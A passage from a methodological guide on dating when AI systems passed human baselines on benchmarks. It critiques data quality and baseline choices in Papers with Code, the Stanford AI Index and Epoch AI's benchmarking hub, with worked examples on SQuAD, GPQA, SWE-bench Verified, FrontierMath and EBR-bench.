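| 23 October 2019 | T5-11B | 90.06% | Yes | Yes |

R.M-Reader appears to beat the previous record by more than eight points, and all 13 results from the next 17 months are lower. The table probably combines the score from a later version of the paper with the date of the first. A real breakthrough could also produce this pattern, but it is less likely because other teams would usually copy it. EFF's notebook lists a system called RMR, probably the same one, under August 2017.

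To see how much this matters, suppose that weak human readers score 70% and strong ones 78% (both figures are invented). FastQAExt passes the lower level on 14 March 2017. With R.M-Reader's listed date, AI passes the upper level eight weeks later. Without R.M-Reader, AI passes it almost 19 months after FastQAExt passed the lower one. The proper fix is to find the version of the R.M-Reader paper that first reported 78.9% and use its date.

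The researchers also trained the system in the BERT row on TriviaQA, another set of questions. The programming interface had a field for results that used additional data. *sota extractor* doesn't list this field, but the copy of the archive at Papers With Code 2 has an "Extra Data" column, so the files probably include the field. The OpenCodePapers table has no such column, and only the model's name indicates the extra training.

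Leaving out both BERT results that used TriviaQA would move the date for passing 80% on exact match from October 2018 to June 2019, when XLNet appeared. But a version of BERT from April 2019 is listed with an F1 score of 90.584% and no exact-match score. Other systems with a similar F1 score are well above 80% on exact match, so this version probably passed 80% before XLNet did. Contributors didn't always enter all of a paper's results, so a compiler should also check the original BERT paper for a result without TriviaQA before accepting the June date.

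Extra training data is usually no reason to exclude a system when dating AI's arrival at a human level, because people also bring knowledge from elsewhere to a test. The exclusion makes more sense for comparing training methods, but even then the rule is hard to apply. BERT, XLNet and T5 were all trained on large collections of text before being trained on any SQuAD questions, so on a strict reading they used extra data. However, a score should not count as a crossing if the system was exposed to the test questions or their answers beforehand.

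Some mistakes show up only when you compare columns. Match-LSTM has an F1 score of 64.7%, barely above its exact-match score of 64.1%. For other systems of that time, F1 is about 8 to 12 points higher than exact match, so the correct figure is probably in the seventies. If the human baseline is 70% F1, this number could delay the crossing from 29 August to 31 October 2016. Contributors also split some systems between rows. LUKE's exact-match score is in the row "LUKE" and its F1 score is in the row "LUKE 483M".

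Finally, the table starts too late. It has no row from the paper that introduced SQuAD, and its first system already scores 64.1%. If weak human readers scored 60%, the table would show only that AI had passed them by 29 August 2016. To find when AI first passed them, a compiler would have to look for results in the benchmark's own paper and in the comparison tables of the earliest papers that used it. This gap is more serious for older benchmarks. Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks in the site's data began to rise only in 2013.

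### How complete the leaderboards are

Many leaderboards have too few results for this procedure. Ott and colleagues used the site's data to study 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, and only 1,935 (51%) had results from at least three different dates. To study the pattern of progress, they required a state-of-the-art history with at least five entries over at least a year, and only 654 benchmarks (17%) had one for any metric. The most popular 10% of language datasets appear in as many papers as the other 90% combined.

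The 654 benchmarks had 1,079 histories, because some had several metrics. Ott and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the histories by shape. In 460, scores rose fairly steadily, which is the easiest pattern for measuring a traversal time. In 378, scores came close to their final level very early, so AI may have passed some or all of the human range before the record had many entries. The other 241 stayed nearly flat and then jumped. A single jump can pass both human levels and give a traversal time of zero, even if unrecorded systems scored in between.

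A benchmark's record may stay flat even while AI improves, because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark or because errors in the test prevent higher scores. Ott and colleagues therefore treat their results mainly as evidence about how researchers use benchmarks, and less as a measure of what AI can do.

Ott and colleagues also estimated how many record results Papers with Code had missed. They randomly picked ten vision and ten language datasets and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. From the citing papers, they randomly sampled 365 and looked for results that were records at the time. Fourteen of the sampled papers (3.84%) had one, which implies about 291 such papers among the 7,595. Papers with Code had record results from 95 papers, so they estimated its coverage at 95/291, or about a third.

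That estimate is rough because it depends on only 14 papers, and allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about a fifth to just over a half. The description of the method also leaves some doubt about what the 14 papers represent, since Ott and colleagues were looking for records the site lacked. If all 14 were missing from the site, the total would be 291 plus 95, and coverage would be about a quarter.

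Even the higher estimates of the site's coverage are too low for dating a crossing reliably. Suppose the site had a third of all records and missed the rest at random. It would include the record that first passed a given human level only one time in three, and the correct records for both ends of a human range only one time in nine. On average, the first record on the site above a given level would come two records after the true crossing. If records came at a steady pace, the delays at the two ends of the range would partly cancel out in the traversal time, but either date could be badly wrong.

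Popular benchmarks are probably better covered than this, since more people wanted to keep them up to date. Ott and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found most papers missing from the site had few citations. So the site is less likely to be missing famous results, but a little-known paper could still have reported the first result above a human baseline.

In a 2021 study, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks, including SQuAD1.1 and the image test CIFAR-100. According to Ott and colleagues' summary of the study, most records came from long-running collaborations between American or Asian universities and large technology companies such as Google and Facebook. Checking the papers of those collaborations is a sensible first step in finding missing records, although it would miss records set by other groups.

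Other general collections are unlikely to fill the gaps. When Blagec and colleagues built the Intelligence Task Ontology, they found that Papers with Code already had the relevant data from two similar projects, AIcollaboratory and State of the Art AI. A benchmark's own leaderboard may be more useful, especially if it kept dated submissions. Papers with Code imported results from several of these leaderboards, including those for SQuAD and for Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, so finding the same score in both places doesn't confirm it.

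A collection's size can also be misleading. In mid-2020, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues counted 32,209 results in the site's data. The Intelligence Task Ontology had only 26,495 a year later, although it drew on about twice as many papers. The earlier count probably treated each metric as a separate result. The ontology averages only about seven results per dataset, which is few for reconstructing several years of progress.

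### The 2026 relaunch

Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, launched a new version of the site in May 2026. He said on Hacker News that AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, read papers and build the leaderboards. He was checking the results himself at the time. Anyone can submit a paper, a code repository or a blog post, and the software adds labels, links and scores.

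The new site is more useful for finding recent leaders than for dating old crossings. Rogge began with prominent papers he already knew had state-of-the-art results and models in Hugging Face's Transformers software library. A system that held a record for three months in 2016 is unlikely to be in either group. For coding tests, the site includes reports on the harness (the software that runs the model during a test), which should help users tell whether two scores are comparable.

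Rogge's announcements give no error rate for the agents. Language models have improved so much since AxCell that its 37.4% is a poor guide to the agents' accuracy, but one person can check only a limited number of results. Anyone using the new site to date a crossing should confirm the score and date in the original paper.

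## Reading the Stanford AI Index's comparison of AI with humans

The AI Index has a human baseline for every benchmark in its main comparison, unlike the EFF notebook's tables and Papers with Code. Readers can use the comparison chart to quickly find which benchmarks AI has passed the human baseline on, and in what year. But the chart doesn't print the human scores, and for at least one benchmark the baseline doesn't seem to come from testing people. Anyone who needs a crossing date should use the chart to find candidate benchmarks, then look up the raw scores of both AI and people.

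### From separate charts to a single scale

The first edition, in 2017, gave each benchmark its own chart in its own units, and several charts included a line for human performance. Later editions put a selection of benchmarks on one chart, with 100% as the human level for each.

The choice of benchmarks affects the overall impression. In the 2024 edition's summary, AI still trailed people in competition mathematics, visual commonsense reasoning and planning. The 2025 chart had eight benchmarks, according to Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, a graphic that uses the Index's data. They included competition mathematics, in which AI had by then passed the human level, but no test of visual commonsense or planning. Voronoi's conclusion that AI had exceeded people in "almost every technical task" therefore applies only to the eight tasks on the chart.

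The 2026 edition kept all eight and added three, for a total of 11:

| Benchmark | What it tests | In the 2025 chart | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Top-5 | Naming objects in photographs, with five guesses | Yes | At or above human level |
| VQA | Answering questions about pictures | Yes | Above, by the 2025 edition |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | Yes | Above, by the 2025 edition |
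| SuperGLUE | Understanding English | Yes | At or above human level |
| MMLU | General knowledge | Yes | At or above human level |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Yes | Above, by the 2025 edition |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | Above |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| AIME | A school mathematics competition | No | At or near human level |
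| OSWorld | Using a computer to carry out tasks | No | Below |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | No | Just below, according to the Index |

The human figure for MMMU differs between editions. Voronoi gives the 2025 baseline as 82.6%. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition has a separate MMMU chart with a line at 88.6%, labelled as the best human expert. The two numbers probably describe middling and top experts from the same study.

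Whether AI has passed the human baseline depends on which of the two figures is used. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November 2025, scored 83.2%, so AI had passed the 82.6% baseline by that day at the latest. It still hadn't passed the 88.6% baseline in February 2026, when the leading model scored 88.2%. It is unclear which baseline the 2026 comparison chart uses. The report's opening summary lists multimodal reasoning (the ability that MMMU tests) among those in which models "meet or exceed human baselines". That is true for the lower baseline, but the leading model was still 0.4 percentage points short of the higher one.

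### How dividing by the human score affects a lead

The 2026 chart has one point per benchmark per year. If *s* is the score of the year's best model and *h* is the human baseline, the height of the point is

*N* = 100 × *s* / *h*.

Stanford HAI explains that 105% means a model performs 5% better than the human baseline. This is correct for the score, but the difference can look quite different if you count mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the human baseline is 81.2%, the score of expert validators. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to beat it, in late 2024, and the best score rose again in 2025.

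| | Experts | o3, late 2024 | Best model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 87.7% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers, relative to experts | 100% | 108.0% | 114.5% |
| Wrong answers | 18.8% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers, relative to experts | 100% | 65% | 37% |

On the chart, the best model of 2025 scores 14.5% higher than the experts. The experts make about 2.7 times as many mistakes as the model. The improvement during 2025 added only 6.5 points on the chart, but it removed 43% of the remaining errors.

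The choice of ratio doesn't affect a crossing date, because both ratios equal 100% when AI and people have the same score. It does affect comparisons of AI's lead across benchmarks. A perfect score would appear as 123% on GPQA Diamond, but as only 113% on MMMU with the 88.6% baseline. The highest possible value is 10,000 / *h*, where *h* is the human baseline in percent, so AI's line can't rise far above 100% on a benchmark where people do very well. A line that flattens out just above 100% may mean only that AI has few questions left to get right.

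The lower part of the scale is also easy to misread. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a program that guesses at random gets about 25% right. The chart would put that program at 31% of the human level.

### Reading a date from yearly points

The chart gives only the year of a crossing. If you read a more exact date from where the line between two points cuts 100%, you can be wrong by a year. In the invented bird benchmark from earlier, the best score was 84% in January 2017 and 91% in November 2018, and experienced birdwatchers scored 90%. The points for those two years would be at 93.3% and 101.1% of the human baseline. If the chart places each point at the start of its year, the line cuts 100% in early November 2017, a year before the real crossing.

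The rule for dating models can also move a crossing from one year to another. OpenAI announced o3's GPQA score in December 2024, so Stanford HAI counts the crossing as 2024. But the version of o3 in another of the report's charts has 16 April 2025 in its name. A database that dates models by their release, as Epoch AI's does, could therefore put the crossing in 2025, even though the two dates are only four months apart.

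### Finding the human baselines

The appendix to the 2026 report has little information about the human scores. It lists the sources of the AI scores, which are leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' papers, blog posts and product releases, but has no similar list for the human baselines.

The references for the chapter help with only two of the 11 benchmarks. They include the papers that introduced GPQA and OSWorld, but not the ones for ImageNet, VQA, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE, MMLU, MATH, MMMU or SWE-bench. (AIME is an exam and has no such paper.)

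The chapter itself gives some human scores, including the figures for GPQA and MMMU. It also reports that the best OSWorld score, 66.3%, is within six percentage points of human performance, which implies a human baseline of about 72% and puts AI at roughly 92% of the human level. ImageNet, VQA, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE and MATH have no sections of their own, and the MMLU section covers MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of the test.

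Stanford HAI also publishes the data behind its charts on Google Drive. Anyone with a chart value and the raw AI score behind it can work out the baseline by turning the formula round:

*h* = 100 × *s* / *N*.

This gives the number that the editors used, but not who took the test. Users have to check the benchmark's own paper for that, and the baseline may be a measured score, one of several groups' scores, or only an estimate.

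Even the printed human scores need checking. For ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, the chapter gives human accuracy as 90.1% in the text and 90.7% on the chart. The conditions of a human test can matter much more than a small discrepancy like this. On LongBench v2, which has questions about long documents, the best model scored 57.7% and human experts scored 53.7%, which would put AI at 107% of the human level. But the experts had only 15 minutes for each question, and they might well have beaten the model with more time.

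### The baseline for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. A system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. The change counts as a success if it passes tests that the system can't see.

The report's summary says that performance on SWE-bench went "from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in a year. The technical chapter gives these figures in a sentence that doesn't mention the baseline. The Decoder, a technology news site, also left it out, writing that performance had jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent. The highest score in the chapter's own SWE-bench chart is 76.8%, as of February 2026, but readers who see the figures without the baseline could easily think that AI now solves nearly every task.

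The chapter's SWE-bench section doesn't give a human score, but we can estimate the baseline the editors used. If 76.8% is between 95% and 100% of that baseline, the baseline is between about 77% and 81%.

The figure for 2024 fits this reasonably well. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists dated scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, including 49.0% on 22 October 2024 and 50.0% on 28 October. With a baseline of 80%, a score of 50% would be 62.5% of the human level. Any higher score from November or December would raise that percentage.

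The 2025 edition of the AI Index gave the best result for 2024 as 71.7%, which OpenAI had reported for o3. For that score to be 60% of the human baseline, the baseline would have to be almost 120%, which is impossible, so the 2026 edition must have used a lower score for 2024. With the 71.7% score and a baseline of 80%, AI would have gone from about 90% of the human level to nearly 100% during 2025, a much smaller rise than one from 60%.

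The human score of about 80% has no obvious source. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of programmers to attempt the benchmark and published how many tasks they solved. Several other kinds of human evidence about the benchmark exist, and people could mistake some of them for a baseline.

The most extensive human data comes from the making of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 experienced Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers assigned to each task. They judged whether the description was clear and the tests were fair, and estimated how long a developer would need, but did not try to solve the tasks themselves. OpenAI wrote that it expected a typical software engineer to solve fewer than 100% of them, but gave no more specific figure.

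*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, came closer to a human trial. METR timed contractors on some of the easiest tasks and found that they took longer than OpenAI's reviewers had estimated. This is useful evidence of how long those tasks take, but even if every contractor had succeeded, we would have learned little about the harder tasks.

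A later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), measured how often project maintainers accept human work. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had accepted all of them in the past. All the human fixes pass the automated tests, because the tests came from the same fixes. The human baseline for the same work could therefore be 100% or 68%, depending on whether it is measured by the tests or by maintainers' reviews. With only 47 fixes, the true rate of acceptance by maintainers could be anywhere from about 54% to 81%.

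METR put its results on a common scale by dividing the AI systems' automated test scores by the human rate of 100% and their acceptance rates by the human rate of 68%. This reduced the average gap between the two measures from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. Dividing an automated test score by 68% would make no sense, because it would compare AI systems' test results with people's acceptance rate.

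One book, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), does give a human score of about 87% with 15 minutes per task, in a list of statistics that doesn't cite a trial. The figure is hard to believe because OpenAI's reviewers thought that only 196 of the 500 tasks (39%) would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and METR's contractors were slower than the reviewers expected.

Faulty tasks set another limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks have errors, so even a perfect programmer might not score much above 90% to 95%.

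The possible baselines lead to very different readings of the same AI score:

| Possible baseline | Basis | 76.8% as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The original human fixes, judged by the tests | 77% |
| 90% to 95% | A perfect programmer, allowing for faulty tasks | 81% to 85% |
| 87% | An uncited figure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 88% |
| About 77% to 81% | Worked out from the AI Index's percentages | 95% to 100% |

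None of these is a measured score for people doing the same task under the same conditions as AI. The Index's chart is good evidence that AI improved at the benchmark during 2025, but it can't show when AI reached a human level, or even that it was close to one.

### Why databases agree with each other

A user who doubts an AI score in the Index may want to compare it with another database. As with Papers with Code and the EFF notebook, a match is little evidence that the score is right if both databases took it from the same source. Suppose two databases each have the wrong score for 10% of their entries. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of entries, and even then they will rarely have the same wrong score. If one database copies the other, both will be wrong about the same 10% of entries, and their scores will always match.

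Many of the sources in this field share their data:

| Figures | Where they came from |
|---|---|
| GPQA scores in the 2026 AI Index | Epoch AI |
| MMMU scores in the 2026 AI Index | Vals.ai, a company that tests models |
| SWE-bench scores in the 2026 AI Index | The benchmark's own leaderboard |
| SWE-bench scores in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* | The same leaderboard |
| AI code changes in METR's review | Epoch AI's test runs |
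| Some scores in earlier AI Index editions | Papers with Code |
| Some scores in Papers with Code | The EFF notebook |

The AI Index copies its GPQA scores from Epoch AI's hub, so checking one against the other doesn't independently confirm them. An older score could have gone from a paper to the EFF notebook, then to Papers with Code and finally to the AI Index. It would appear in three databases, although only one person had copied it from the paper.

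The EFF notebook and the AI Index also had a contributor in common, Jack Clark. He helped compile one of the lists that EFF merged into its notebook. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists him as co-director of the Index, and he was still on its steering committee in 2026. This doesn't prove that the Index copied any particular score from EFF. But the Index's first edition came out in the same year as the notebook and covered some of the same tests, so users should check whether matching scores came from the same source before treating one as confirmation of the other.

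Stanford HAI assumes that the scores companies report are accurate, and Epoch AI supplements its own tests with scores from outside sources. If a company overstates a result, both databases could include it, even if neither copies from the other. A new test by an outsider is much better confirmation of a result than finding the company's score in a second database.

The 2026 AI Index gives two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. The score is "77.2%+" in a timeline of new models and 71.4% in the SWE-bench chart. The chart includes only results from one standard harness, so the difference probably comes from the testing software, as it did with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores.

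### Checking the claim that 42% of questions are invalid

The 2026 AI Index also warns about errors in benchmarks. Its technical chapter reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the chart's vertical axis is labelled "Precision@50", which is not an error rate. If 42% of GSM8K's questions were invalid, no crossing on it would mean much.

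The data come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Its method finds questions that are likely to be faulty, based on which AI models answered them correctly, so that experts don't have to read a whole benchmark. Models that do well on a good question should also tend to do well on the others. If weaker models get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous.

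For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked and gave the top 50 to a reviewer, usually a specialist in the subject. Precision@50, the share of those 50 that turned out to be invalid, measures how well the method finds bad questions. The share should be far lower in the rest of the benchmark, because the reviewer saw only the most suspicious questions.

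The Index seems to have made a second mistake by reading counts as percentages. In the original chart, the number beside each bar is the number of invalid questions out of 50. The highest precision that Truong and colleagues report is 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The Index's chart also shows 9%, 23% and 31%, which can't be shares of 50 questions because each question counts for 2%. The GSM8K result is therefore almost certainly 42 invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious.

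Those 42 questions are 4.2% of the 997 that Truong and colleagues analysed. The true share is higher, because reviewers didn't check the other questions in that exercise. An earlier team had marked 88 of the 997 (8.8%) as invalid, and Truong and colleagues' reviewer found another 16, bringing the total to 104 (10.4%).

The share also depends on what counts as invalid. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30. But in 93% of those cases the problem was the automatic grading, which could for example accept "$7" and reject "$7.00". Only about two of the 100 questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key.

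These faults need different remedies before a crossing can be dated. A wrong answer key lowers the highest score that a careful person or a good AI system can get, so both need new scores from a corrected key. If a person marked the human answers, a grading fault may affect only the AI systems. The recorded crossing could then be later than the real one, and regrading the AI answers would be enough to correct it.

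## Using Epoch AI's benchmarking data

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub is the most useful of the four sources for dating crossings since 2023. Epoch AI tests many models itself under consistent conditions and publishes enough detail for other people to check most of the results. But the hub's human scores are scattered across description pages, charts and articles, so anyone dating a crossing has to collect them by hand. Epoch AI also combines the hub's scores into an index of general capability, but the index doesn't include a human score.

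### From two tests to 59

Epoch AI (2024) opened its benchmarking hub on 27 November 2024 with results for two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and MATH Level 5, the hardest questions from the MATH competition set. In February 2025 it rebuilt the hub and changed how it ran the tests. It began to publish the prompt, the model's answer and the score for each question, and could often add a new model's results on the day of its release.

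The hub has since grown. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes two additions from summer 2026. In MirrorCode, AI systems rebuild existing programs from scratch, and in EBR-bench they play a complex board game repeatedly. The capability index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI's list of the 59 has separate entries for the old versions of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the June 2026 versions, so it contains 57 different tests.

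The scores come from three kinds of source:

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks in the index | Examples | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own test runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, Chess Puzzles | The settings, the code and, for many tests, every answer |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI, SimpleBench, OSWorld | The leaderboard that the entry links to |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, SuperGLUE | The report that the entry links to |

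The download keeps Epoch AI's own runs in one table and results from elsewhere in another. The two are best kept apart when looking for a crossing, because the methods behind the outside results vary much more. For example, Epoch AI's *GeoBench* reports that the maintainers of that test, in which a model works out where a photograph was taken, used 100 images from one map for most models but as few as 20 for some expensive ones. With 20 images, each one is worth five percentage points and the standard error of a score can be as high as 11 points, so a model could easily pass a human baseline by luck.

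Epoch AI's *Use this data* (2024) offers the results as spreadsheet files, online tables, and through a small Python library. The library is the best choice for dating crossings because it keeps the links between results and models, which the spreadsheet files partly lose. It also includes an example script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time. Users of Papers with Code had to rebuild this state-of-the-art history themselves.

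### How Epoch AI tests a model

Epoch AI runs its tests with Inspect, a free program from the UK government. On GPQA Diamond and its two main tests of competition mathematics, Epoch AI asks the model to reason step by step, gives it no worked examples and uses an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question). It uses each developer's default temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

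A model's answers vary between runs, so Epoch AI repeats the tests, running most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5. The hub's main chart shows the average score with an error bar of one standard error on each side. A bar that size should contain the true score only about two times in three, so someone checking a crossing should double its length to get roughly 95% confidence.

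Running a model more times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the error from which questions the test happens to contain. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 16 runs produce 3,168 answers. If those were answers to 3,168 different questions, the standard error for a score of 55% would be about 0.9 points. In practice it is about three points, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time.

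Users can read the model's answers in an online log viewer, which helps when a score looks odd. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged only 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because a model gets no credit for answers that aren't in the required form. Failures like this could delay the crossing date for a low human baseline, and a table of averages wouldn't show why. However, Epoch AI withholds the logs for MATH Level 5 because of copyright, and for FrontierMath it shows only the answers to public problems.

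### When Epoch AI and a developer disagree

Anthropic announced a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released on 22 October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Epoch AI attributes it to different test settings but can't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

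Suppose the human baseline is 60% and no earlier model had reached it. AI crossed the baseline on 22 October 2024 by Anthropic's figure, but only later, with a better model, by Epoch AI's. The delay depends on how fast scores are rising. If the best score is rising by 20 points a year, a ten-point gap between the two figures moves the crossing by six months.

If scores rose steadily, a constant gap between announced scores and Epoch AI's would cancel out of the traversal time, as a constant lag in dates would. But taking the lower crossing from Epoch AI's tests and the upper one from developers' announcements would make the traversal time six months too short, and the reverse would make it six months too long.

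A gap of ten points on GPQA Diamond seems to be unusual. Epoch AI later compared its own results with announced scores for eight models, one from each of eight developers:

| Model | Announced | Epoch AI's result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
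| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. (The figure for Mistral Large came from an outside tester, whose result the company endorsed.) The comparison is good evidence against widespread exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, but its standard errors are two to three points, so it would probably miss an exaggeration of that size. When scores are close to the human baseline, that could be enough to change which model appears to cross it first.

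Reported scores can differ more on tests that involve more than answering a question. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's run gave 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on a different selection of problems.

### Missing models and misleading dates

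Epoch AI can run benchmarks only on models it has access to. It therefore has no results of its own for models that stayed inside a company, and it gives Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher as examples. If such a model was the first to pass a human baseline, the hub's crossing date will be too late.

Epoch AI also leaves out base models, which are trained to continue a text but not yet to follow instructions or hold a conversation. This makes little difference for recent years, because nearly every leading model has had a chat version, but it matters more before 2023, when many of the strongest language models were base models.

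The index excludes every model from before 2023 because the hub has too few scores for them. Some of the hub's tests are much older, such as LAMBADA, a 2016 test of predicting the last word of a passage. If the earliest model with a score on such a test is already above the human baseline, the hub shows only that AI crossed the baseline by that model's release date.

The hub dates each result by the model's release, so a result can be dated earlier than its benchmark. For example, the hub has GPQA Diamond results for gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from 13 June 2023, but GPQA came out that November and the hub opened a year later. The release date is usually the better choice for dating a crossing because it shows when the public could first use a system that good, even if nobody had yet measured it.

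Epoch AI sometimes tests a model before its release. It did so with GPT-5.4, to which it had early access, according to *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5 Pro had no API at first, so Epoch AI typed problems into the public web app and graded the answers by hand. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six of the 48 hardest problems that way. When Epoch AI could run its usual test, the model again solved six, but not all the same ones.

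Late testing can also give an old model the benefit of newer methods. In EBR-bench, a model plays for so long that the software has to summarise earlier events to make room for new ones. Epoch AI tried two settings for how often this happens, and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with one than the other. If Epoch AI finds a better setting a year after a model's release and retests it, the higher score will still appear at the release date.

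Repeat testing can also remove models from the record. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of its chess test, re-ran every model it could, and stopped showing the old scores. Any model no longer available for testing would have dropped out, and the missing scores could make a crossing appear later than it happened. Saving a dated copy of the data is therefore sensible.

### Which benchmarks have a human score

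At least five of the hub's benchmarks have a published human score, but these scores are not in a standard place. Epoch AI's guide to the downloads describes only results for AI models.

| Benchmark | Human score | Who took part | Where Epoch AI gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Puzzles | 40% to 75% | Five rated players | Description page and a separate spreadsheet |
| EBR-bench | An average and a top score | 13 people | Lines on the chart |
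| FrontierMath | 19% or 35%, before adjustment | About 40 people in eight teams | An article and a separate spreadsheet |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | Nine people | Description page |
| VPCT | 100% | Three volunteers | Description page |

Other pages, such as GeoBench's, have no human score. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, Epoch AI gives the time a skilled person needs (a median of about 1.6 hours per task) but not how often people succeed, so the figure can't serve as a baseline for a success rate.

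SimpleBench and VPCT each have only one human level, so they can give a crossing date but not a traversal time. SimpleBench consists of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, its human baseline comes from nine people who answered only some of the 213 questions. The benchmark's own site has listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, 1.8 points below the human score. The model's standard error is about 2.6 points, so the gap is too small to show that people are still ahead.

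VPCT problems involve predicting which of three buckets a ball will fall into after rolling down some ramps. Epoch AI's *VPCT* reports that all three volunteers got all 100 problems right. AI can match this baseline only with a perfect score, so a single mistake would delay the crossing. Someone compiling crossing dates might reasonably choose a slightly lower threshold, such as 95%, as long as they make the choice clear to readers.

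Chess Puzzles looks more promising, because the players had ratings from 1700 to 2400. Each tried to find the best move in 20 positions. But Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) shows that the scores don't follow the ratings closely:

| Player's rating | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (from a chess website) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

With 20 puzzles, the standard error of each score is around ten points, so these results are too imprecise to show how much better a 2400 player is than a 1700 player. The 20 puzzles given to people were also harder than the rest, and AI models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set of 100. Comparing a person's score on the 20 with a model's score on the 100 therefore makes AI look too good. When the test came out in December 2025, the best AI score was below 40%, so no leading model had passed any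 of the five players.

EBR-bench comes closest to providing the data needed to calculate a traversal time, because it has two human levels from people who played under nearly the same conditions as the AI systems. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the human trial, which ran from 15 July to 15 August 2026. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional contacts and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. It excluded two who dropped out early. The others normally played the game ten times, and the better of their last two attempts counted. The same rule applies to AI systems. The best human score was 21 objectives out of 21.

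Early AI scores were well below those of expert players. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Epoch AI reported that leading models scored higher on average than the median person and occasionally matched the best one. However, the game changed between the human trial and the latest AI tests. Epoch AI banned a card in September 2026, after Astra discovered how to use it to bypass many of the game's difficulties. Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models, but the human scores still come from games that included the card, and the best human player had used it. Matching that player without the card is harder, so the recorded date when AI reached the top human level may be too late.

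### The human trial on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's human trial on FrontierMath shows how much can depend on the choice of human score. Epoch AI scheduled the event for 30 March 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and offered each participant $150 and a chance at prizes (*FrontierMath competition*). About 40 people took part, a mix of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and specialists with more advanced training. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI.

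Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini-medium, which was the best AI system on the benchmark at the time. The system solved five problems, or 22%.

| Human figure | Score | Problems solved out of 23 | Had AI passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the usual range for teams | 13% | 3 | Yes |
| Average team | 19% | About 4.4 | Yes |
| High end of the usual range for teams | 26% | 6 | No |
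| All teams combined | 35% | 8 | No |

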